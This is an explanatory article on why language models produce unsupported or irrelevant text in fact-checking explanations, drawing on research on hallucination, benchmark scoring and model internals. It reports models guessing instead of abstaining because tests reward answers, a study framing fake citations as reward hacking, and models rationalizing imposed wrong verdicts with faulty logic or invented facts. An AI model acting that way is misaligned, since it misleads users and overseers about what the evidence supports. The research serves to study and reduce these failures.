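# Hallucination in Fact-Checking Explanations Written by Language Models

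## What is a fact-checking explanation, and what text does not belong in it?

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public statement is true. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes do it by hand, and a single claim can take a professional hours or days. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of this work. A system takes in a claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict, such as true, false or not enough evidence. Many systems now also return an explanation, a passage of prose explaining why the evidence leads to the verdict. It is usually written by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These explanations read smoothly, but some of their content has no basis in the evidence, which researchers call hallucination, and some is irrelevant.

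### From a Facebook post to an explanation

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the process into detecting a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim. Verification includes predicting a verdict and producing an explanation, which they call a "justification". Generative models have not changed this process much. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, review 199 papers and describe the same sequence, except that the last step can now produce a complete fact-checking article.

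A claim about the American comedian Jeff Foxworthy shows the steps. A Facebook post credited Foxworthy with a list of one-liners about living in a nation "founded by geniuses but is run by idiots". Facebook's programme against false news flagged the post.

The evidence comes next, in this case an article by human fact-checkers. They searched online and found no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list, but they did find forum users crediting a man named Fritz Edmunds. They also found that Snopes had investigated in 2013 and tentatively concluded that Edmunds was the original compiler. Edmunds had posted the list on his blog with a disclaimer that some of the ideas came from an email. The post's web address included the words "channeling Jeff Foxworthy".

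The claim gets the verdict "False" when checked against this evidence. Guo and colleagues would often prefer "refuted", because most systems never assess the evidence itself and can only report whether a claim agrees with it. The model then writes the explanation, though in some systems it writes the explanation before the verdict. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the claim, the verdict and the article. The model restated the verdict and wrote that the claim was inaccurate and misleading, and that there was no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list.

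That case is easy because the evidence already contained the answer. No such article exists for a new claim, so the system has to assemble its evidence from whatever its search finds.

Fact-checkers regard the explanation as a central part of the job. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals from five continents. The director of a Polish organisation said that without explanations "it would be censorship". Another compared the work to a mathematics class in which pupils must show how they got the answer. All ten spoke of giving readers the sources and tools they had used so that readers could repeat the check, and one described spelling out the steps down to the page number of a document. Guo and colleagues also favour explanations because merely calling a statement false often fails to convince people and may even strengthen their belief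 in it. They rely on a 2012 source for this "backfire" effect, but the case for letting readers repeat the check does not depend on that effect.

The same interviews suggest that fact-checkers would want to check a machine's explanation against its sources. An American journalist said that if an AI tool gave her sources, she would click through to each one and make sure "it says what the AI says it says". Text that misreports its source does not belong in the explanation.

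### One token at a time

A GPT-style model (GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer") produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the text so far consists of the Foxworthy claim, the fact-checkers' article, an instruction to explain the verdict, and the words "Forum users credited Fritz". The token "Edmunds" should have a high probability, because the article contains that name right after "Fritz". "Foxworthy" will also have some probability, because it occurs throughout the same text. If the program picks "Foxworthy", the model computes every later token from a text that contains the name "Fritz Foxworthy".

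In symbols, let c be the claim, e the evidence and x₁ to xₙ the tokens of the explanation. The probability of the whole explanation is a product with one factor for each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c, e) = P(x₁ | c, e) × P(x₂ | x₁, c, e) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c, e)

Each factor is the probability that a particular token comes next. The evidence e affects every factor, strongly in a good model, but none of them measures whether the finished sentence follows from e.

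The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, describes the first stage of training as predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, with no labels showing which statements are true or false. Vykopal and colleagues link the unsupported statements in fact-checking output to this word-by-word procedure. The procedure cannot fully explain them, because it also produces the accurate sentences.

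### Hallucination, and two meanings of "faithful"

The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it originally described something useful, such as filling in the missing detail of a blurred image. In research on text it has two meanings. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", so one needs the source to identify it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for "plausible yet incorrect statements", which are judged against facts about the world. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers both meanings. Closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model that should work from a supplied text adds things the text lacks. Open-domain hallucination is false information about the world, given without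 reference to a particular text. Fact-checking explanations are closed-domain writing, so the first step is to compare them with the evidence.

An explanation is faithful to the evidence if every statement in it follows from the evidence, and factual if every statement in it is true. Faithful explanations are usually factual, and factual ones are usually faithful, but there are exceptions. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, including an article about the race for London mayor that didn't mention the year of the election. A model's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, which was factual but not faithful to the article.

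The Foxworthy case offers similar examples. "Foxworthy, a native of Georgia, did not write the list" contains a true detail that appears nowhere in the evidence. The article fully supports the sentence "The list touches on abortion, Muslims and federal debt", but that sentence doesn't help explain who wrote the list. And if the forum users and Snopes named the wrong author, an explanation that repeated their account of Edmunds would be false even though it was faithful to the evidence.

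Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues would accept one in a summary if it makes the summary richer, and they point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. That argument is weaker for a fact-check, because readers should be able to trace each statement to a source. They can't trace a detail the model supplied from its training, even if it is correct.

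"Faithful" also has another meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. Guo and colleagues adopt this sense for fact-checking, while Kim and colleagues mean consistency with the evidence, so "faithful explanation" can mean different things in two papers on the same task. Suppose a model met the Snopes article during training and output "False" from memory. Asked to explain, it then wrote a paragraph about forum users and Fritz Edmunds in which every sentence followed from the evidence. The paragraph would still misreport where the verdict came from. Below, "faithful" on its own means faithful to the evidence, and "faithfulness to the reasoning" refers to the other sense.

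Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility, which is how convincing they find an explanation. The danger is greatest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers fact-checking, adds a separate property called utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as making a more accurate decision.

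Human fact-checkers do not publish a full record of their reasoning either. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that research is chaotic and that the published article is much more orderly. A reader can still follow the steps in the article and check whether they support the verdict.

Fluency, a narrower quality than plausibility, is how natural and readable a text is, whether or not it is true. Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text gives an impression of fluency and seems grounded in the source, which makes it hard to spot at first glance. In the London mayor example, several models invented politicians or gave real ones the wrong office, but every summary was fluent and on topic.

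These terms separate three failures. The first is a wrong verdict, such as labeling the Foxworthy claim "True", and it is the only one that a test scoring verdicts alone would catch. The second is a correct verdict with an unsupported detail in the explanation, as when a system labels the claim "False" but adds that a forum credited Elon Musk. Vykopal and colleagues call a correct verdict based on invented evidence or bad reasoning a "verification hallucination". The third is misreporting how the verdict was reached, as the system that answered from memory did, even though its verdict was correct and its explanation well supported.

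### Nine kinds of error

Researchers commonly sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, a distinction that Maynez and colleagues set out for summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", combining a name and an office that both occurred in the article. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source does not contain, as when another summary gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel. Extrinsic material can also be true, such as the year "2016", which was correct but did not appear in the article.

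Ji and colleagues kept both terms but changed their definitions. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Maynez and colleagues had classed "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because its words came from the article, although the article neither confirmed nor refuted it. Under the later definition it would be extrinsic.

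Kim and colleagues built on the older version. Following earlier work on summaries and chart captions, they applied the intrinsic and extrinsic labels to entities, events and noun phrases. They then added three error types for fact-checking. The table gives their nine types with their Foxworthy examples, slightly reworded.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
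| Intrinsic entity | A name, number or date from the evidence comes out wrong | A web forum credited Fritz Foxworthy with the list. | Unsupported |
| Extrinsic entity | A name, number or date appears that the evidence lacks | A web forum credited Elon Musk with the list. | Unsupported |
| Intrinsic event | The text misreports an event in the evidence | The fact-checkers found no credible evidence that a forum credited Edmunds. | Unsupported |
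| Extrinsic event | The text adds an event that the evidence lacks | Foxworthy found that Edmunds had made the "redneck" jokes. | Unsupported |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | A description from the evidence lands on the wrong thing | They found the original user crediting Edmunds. (In the evidence, "original" describes the compiler.) | Unsupported |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | The text adds a description that the evidence lacks | They found a mysterious user crediting Edmunds. | Unsupported |
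| Incoherent reasoning | The steps do not connect, or give the conclusion little support | While searching online, they found no credible evidence that he wrote this list that touches on abortion. | Unsupported |
| Overgeneralisation | The conclusion goes further than the evidence | Edmunds spread the rumour and put the blame on Foxworthy. | Unsupported |
| Irrelevant evidence | A sourced statement has no direct connection to the claim | Foxworthy is famous for his "You might be a redneck if" jokes. | Irrelevant |

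The last column, which is not part of their scheme, sorts the types by what a reader would find on checking the text. Unsupported text states something that the evidence does not support, while irrelevant text may be true and sourced but does not help settle the claim. Incoherent reasoning is harder to classify. The example in the table follows a sentence of the source article almost word for word and is hard to see as an error on its own, so the fault must lie in the argument around it. An explanation that presents one statement as a reason for another asserts a connection between them. If the evidence does not support that connection, the text is unsupported even when each statement has a source.

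Whether a sentence is irrelevant is also more a matter of judgement than the table suggests. A human fact-checker might well keep the sentence about Foxworthy's fame for "You might be a redneck if" jokes. It does not show who wrote the list, but it helps explain why people believed he had, since the list imitates his formula.

Actual errors tend to be subtler than the Elon Musk example. In the source article, the fact-checkers reported that they could not find credible evidence of Foxworthy's authorship. GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no such evidence, which is a stronger claim. When Kim and colleagues had other copies of the model look for mistakes, one flagged the sentence as too definitive and classified it as an extrinsic event error, although overgeneralisation seems to fit better. The categories overlap, so counts of individual error types deserve less confidence than the judgement that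 a sentence goes beyond its evidence. Human annotators who used the scheme on a small sample found at least one error in most of the explanations.

Here, "unintended text" means both unsupported and irrelevant text. The phrase comes from the abstract of the survey by Ji and colleagues, who wrote that neural text generation is "prone to hallucinate unintended text". They were writing about tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation, and they formally defined hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A well-sourced sentence about Foxworthy's jokes is neither, so including irrelevant text makes the phrase broader than their definition. The broader meaning suits fact-checking because an accurate sentence about something else doesn't help a reader understand why a claim is false.

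## Why do language models state things that nothing supports?

A language model will produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict the next token. They then argue that later training leaves many of the errors in place because most tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which released an earlier version as a preprint in 2025. Their main examples are false statements about facts that a model has to supply from memory. A fact-checking system is also given evidence, so their argument explains only part of what goes wrong in its explanations.

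### Writing and sorting

The proof compares writing statements with judging whether given statements are valid, and it shows that a model that judges badly must also write invalid statements.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The sorting test takes half of its items from valid training text and the other half at random from E. A language model needs no extra training for this test, because it already assigns a probability to every text. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

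writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because false statements make up half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model misclassifies a false statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore writes the statement more than twice as often as the statement appears in the test.

The model can also go wrong by giving valid statements a probability below the threshold. These statements' share of the test is half their share of the training text. If the model resembles its training text, it gives statements below the threshold about the same total probability as the training text does. The valid ones can take up only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to errors. The term |V|/|E| accounts for the valid statements' part.

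The last term, δ, allows for a model that does not resemble its training text in this way. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. A model with a small gap is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches how often it rains. The first stage of training tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to predict the training text better. If the model gave these statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would improve its predictions.

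The formula can be illustrated with a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text and a model that gives all 365 dates the same probability, leaving out "I don't know" for now. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and the model therefore sorts every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the sorting error rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum writing error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The real rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

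### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from a model's training text by using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

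The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only one for that person, about 20% of new questions about birthdays will concern people the text left out. The model's errors come from these questions. The birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how common such questions are, and the model may well have memorised them.

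The full result has correction terms too. With s for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For the 100 million birthdays, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the minimum for a calibrated model is 18%. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the best such a model can do. They report that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely support the relationship.

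The result does not cover facts that appear often. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on personal web pages and in other publications, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

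### Why guessing pays

Developers post-train a base model using instructions, human preferences or rewards. This reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

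Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even so, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

They recommend an old remedy from school examinations, which is to take points off for wrong answers. Choose a level of confidence t above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The OpenAI preprint gave it as 2, which was a slip.) If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

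q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

The average score for answering is positive only if q, the chance of being right, is above 0.75. An answer with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Under this rule, a model scores higher on average by answering in the first case and abstaining in the second.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models' results show how much the rule matters. The last column applies the three-point penalty to those results.

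| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the other model despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers, but with the penalty it scores far lower. Both penalized scores are negative, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would score higher than either model.

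The prompts in those runs did not mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the scoring rule into each question, and they tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so stating the penalty clearly did not stop them from answering too often.

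That makes it harder to say how much of the problem is due to scoring. In the same experiment, one safeguard was to have each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have reason to leave the safeguard out. This demonstrates the incentive but does not measure how much it shaped the models people use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experiment on citations, makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering as causes but do not separate the two empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards matter.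 It found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers.

In fact-checking, unlike in a quiz, a system can be correct when it answers "not enough evidence", because that is one of the possible verdicts. But if a test scores only the verdict, the system gets the same score whether its explanation is cautious or contains invented details.

### What the argument leaves out

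The minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. The OpenAI preprint describes a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so δ is large and the formula allows an error rate of zero. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate errors, because a calibrated model would abstain only about as often as the text does and would still make errors on questions where the text would give an answer. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, as reinforcement learning did with GPT-4, so the minimum does not necessarily apply to a finished chat model.

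Others maintain that hallucination is unavoidable for any model. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a proof based on Cantor's diagonal argument. They number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the "correct" answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once. They also point to problems that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as whether a program will ever stop running.

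This conflicts with Kalai and colleagues' result less than it seems to. The first proof uses a set of correct answers constructed to make the models fail, so it does not show how often a model would fail on questions that people ask. It also treats "I don't know" as a failure whenever the constructed answer is something else, whereas Kalai and colleagues count abstention as valid. A model can avoid giving a false answer by abstaining, even though no model can answer every question correctly.

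Some of the other assumptions matter for fact-checking. The singleton result treats each fact as random, unrelated to every other fact, and written in only one way. Birthdays come close to that, but the reasons a claim is false usually do not. The main formula is also uninformative about a choice between "true" and "false". With one right answer and one wrong one, |V|/|E| equals 1 and cancels whatever the first term contributes. (Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions.) The formula is more informative about explanations, which can go wrong in far more ways. In the simplest version of the theory, however, one falsehood makes the whole text an error, so a long explanation with a single wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout.

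The most important gap is that the singleton rate has no bearing on whether a model correctly copies the evidence it is given. The name Fritz Edmunds may appear rarely or never in a model's training text, but it is in the article that the model has to explain. The main formula can include a prompt, and one could count every departure from the evidence as an error, but something other than a missing fact would have to cause those errors.

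Kalai and colleagues also discuss another cause, a model that handles the text in front of it badly. Their simplest example is a trigram model, an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it must be wrong at least half the time. The OpenAI preprint adds a newer case, in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer was in the question, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word out and got it right.

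The argument from memory applies best when the evidence is missing a detail. If the Foxworthy article does not give the date of a forum post and the model supplies one anyway, the error is much like inventing a birthday. Searching for evidence reduces such errors, but if the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. A model makes a different kind of mistake when it is given the correct name but attaches it to the wrong person.

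### Signals for familiar names

The statistical argument is based only on a model's probabilities, not on the computations that produce them. Researchers have also studied those computations, partly to find out whether they differ between facts the model can recall and facts it cannot.

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers. A pattern in those numbers, which researchers call a direction, can correspond to a property of the text. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller program that breaks each list into a few active components chosen from thousands. They studied small models, mainly the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1.

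They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared the components that were active on the last token of each name. One component was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. The same two components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. The component for unknown names was active even on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

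To test whether these components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline to answer a separate question about a famous player. Removing the component's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined to answer.

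They also found a likely mechanism for the effect. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts about a name forward to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" component made these heads draw less on the name, even if it was famous, and strengthening the "known" component made them draw on it more.

The components came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training used a signal that was already there. These results call for caution because the changes were large, around twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama. The signal also did not enable the model to judge its own knowledge well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still favoured "yes".

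Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. In a conversation, components that lead to a refusal are active by default, and components that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it has no facts about anyone of that name. When researchers made the signal misfire by strengthening the familiar-name components, the model named a sport apparently at random.

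The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people had written. Karpathy's name had activated the familiar-name components, which suppressed the refusal. The model could not recall a paper of his and instead gave a plausible title from his field. When researchers weakened those components enough, the model declined to answer. This explanation is incomplete, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name components was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

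This kind of misfire could easily affect fact-checking, because claims are often about famous people. A model can recognize Jeff Foxworthy's name without having any facts about who wrote a particular list. However, these experiments tested recall without a source document, so they do not show whether the signal matters when the model has an article to work from.

A model can also recognise a name and still be wrong about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a separate signal of uncertainty, using questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered correctly or wrongly. One component, measured just before the answer began, separated the two groups with a score of 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In ordinary text, the same component was active on phrases about missing information, such as "remains under investigation". The model thus gave wrong answers despite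 having some internal signal of its errors.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Later work looked at individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the key words of the answer. They then used a statistical method to pick out the neurons that best predicted a wrong answer, and found that these made up less than 0.1% of the total.

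In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, these neurons identified wrong answers to trivia questions with 83% accuracy, compared with 68% for the same number of neurons chosen at random. On biomedical questions, the figures were 74% and 67%. In a smaller Llama model, however, the method did worse than randomly chosen neurons on questions about things that do not exist, with 43% accuracy against 51%.

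Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as the one in a question about a cat's feathers, to give up correct answers when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Reducing it generally had the opposite effect, though some models did not follow the pattern at every setting. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of the truth, and that hallucination is one result.

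They also traced the neurons back to the base models, where the same neurons still predicted wrong answers better than chance. Post-training had changed most of them relatively little. This fits the claim that hallucination begins in the first stage of training, although it does not test the formula that Kalai and colleagues proved.

It is less certain whether these neurons form a single mechanism. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested the predictor they built from trivia questions on other sets of questions, but never checked whether a new search using those sets would find the same neurons. A predictor can work on a new task even if other neurons matter more there.

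In the test most revealing for fact-checking, they gave the models a passage with false information, for example about Marie Curie, and counted an answer that followed the passage as over-compliance. That makes sense if the aim is factuality, but an explanation that is faithful to the evidence has to follow the passage even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Turning these neurons down might therefore make a model less likely to repeat a false article, but also less likely to report a true one accurately when what it learned in training is wrong.

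## Why does the request for an explanation invite unsupported text?

A system that returns only a verdict writes a word or two. If it must also explain the verdict, it writes perhaps a hundred more words to support it, though the verdict may be wrong and the evidence may be incomplete. It may also have to name its sources. These demands cause errors that answering a quiz question would not.

### Verdict first or explanation first

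*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) compares how fact-checking systems combine the tasks of reaching a verdict and explaining it. In the earliest systems, separate components produced the verdict and the explanation, and the two could contradict each other. Some later systems prevent this by passing the finished verdict to the component that writes the explanation. Others produce both together, or write the explanation first and base the verdict on it.

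The order of the verdict and the explanation matters because, in a GPT-style model, later tokens depend on earlier ones. If "False" comes first, the most likely continuation is an argument for "False", even if the evidence supports the claim. If the explanation comes first, the verdict depends on the explanation, including any mistakes in it.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested how far a model will go to defend a wrong verdict by filling in the verdict and having the model write the explanation around it. This was possible because the model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. The model also had evidence about each claim. Its explanation defended the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, mostly through faulty logic (37% of all cases) and less often by inventing facts (13%). In the other 44%, the explanation contradicted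 the imposed verdict and supported the correct one.

One claim gave 26 October 2020 as the date of Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The evidence included her confirmation but not its date. When the model was made to call the claim false, it wrote that the confirmation took place on 26 September. A search for invented facts would catch that error but miss the more common cases in which a faulty argument uses correct facts.

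Devasier then reversed the test by giving the model these explanations and asking for a verdict. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it received explanations written by people. A bad explanation can produce a wrong verdict, so putting the explanation first does not remove the danger.

When Devasier imposed nothing and only changed the order, accuracy hardly moved:

| Model | Verdict first | Explanation first |
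|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |

These are single runs on 500 claims, so differences of one to three points could easily be chance. Qwen3 also ran in thinking mode, so it could reason before writing either part. LLaDA produced a verdict within its first few steps even when the instructions put the explanation first. When Devasier stopped it from filling in the verdict until 90% of the explanation was in place, its accuracy fell to 71.9%. It had often reached the correct verdict early and then reversed it as errors built up in the explanation.

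Long explanations can also make a system more likely to reject true claims. Many explanation-first systems split a claim into parts and call it true only if every part passes. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a fault, independently of the others, two checks would reject a true claim about 10% of the time, and ten checks about 40%. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models made more checks than ordinary chat models and tended to label an item fake if any one check failed, which biased them towards "fake". Many of the extra checks were unnecessary and added irrelevant text.

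Predicting a verdict and explaining it can conflict when one model is trained to do both. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained a model to build explanations out of sentences from a finished fact-check. When they also trained it to predict the verdict, its verdicts improved but its explanations became less like the human-written ones. The researchers suspect that the model began choosing the sentences it needed for the verdict. Even so, Eldifrawi and colleagues note that the jointly produced explanations were more complete and better overall.

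Being given the verdict in advance can help a model if the verdict is right. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Truong and Tian (2026) had a small Llama model write whole fact-checking articles from source documents. On 200 claims, switching to a prompt built around the human fact-checkers' verdict raised the score for accurate citation from 0.051 to 0.210. They suggest that the model no longer had to work out a conclusion while keeping track of its sources. However, the score for agreement with the human-written article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311, so the model still did not reproduce the reasoning behind the verdict. A working system would have to supply its own verdict, and LLaDA's behaviour shows what can happen when that verdict is wrong.

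### Filling gaps from memory

A model usually receives only a selection of the available evidence. Truong and Tian's system, for instance, grouped similar documents and aimed to keep no more than ten sentences from each group. The selected sentences often lack dates, names and causes, and a model may fill these in from memory, as LLaDA did with the Barrett date.

Some early experiments let the model write the evidence itself. In *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (2023), GPT-3.5 checked one claim against a letter from the actor Sean Connery to Steve Jobs and treated the letter as genuine. Reuters had reported in 2020 that it was fake.

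More recent models also judge claims from memory. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 for verdicts without giving it any evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of the claims, which was the only answer faithful to what it had been given, and reached a verdict on the rest. They also had the model write documents for and against each claim to guide the system's search for evidence. The model sometimes refused to write in support of a claim it judged false. About half of the evidence the system found was unique to one slant, so a model's own judgment of a claim can affect which evidence it later has to explain. The final verdicts still stayed fairly stable.

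Studies disagree about what a model does when its memory conflicts with the evidence. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites some in which models relied too much on memory and others in which they followed the documents. One study found that models accepted a coherent document that contradicted their memory if it was all they had, but favoured their memory when they also had a document that supported it. Fact-checkers often face the second situation, since a search on a disputed claim tends to return both sides.

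A model's confidence also affects whether it follows the evidence it is given. Mohsin and colleagues report that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the supplied text when they are unsure. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this on fact-checking claims with seven models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked each model for a verdict on each claim several times without evidence and counted it as confident if its answers all agreed. When a model was confident and wrong, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. All seven were corrected more often when they were wrong but unsure.

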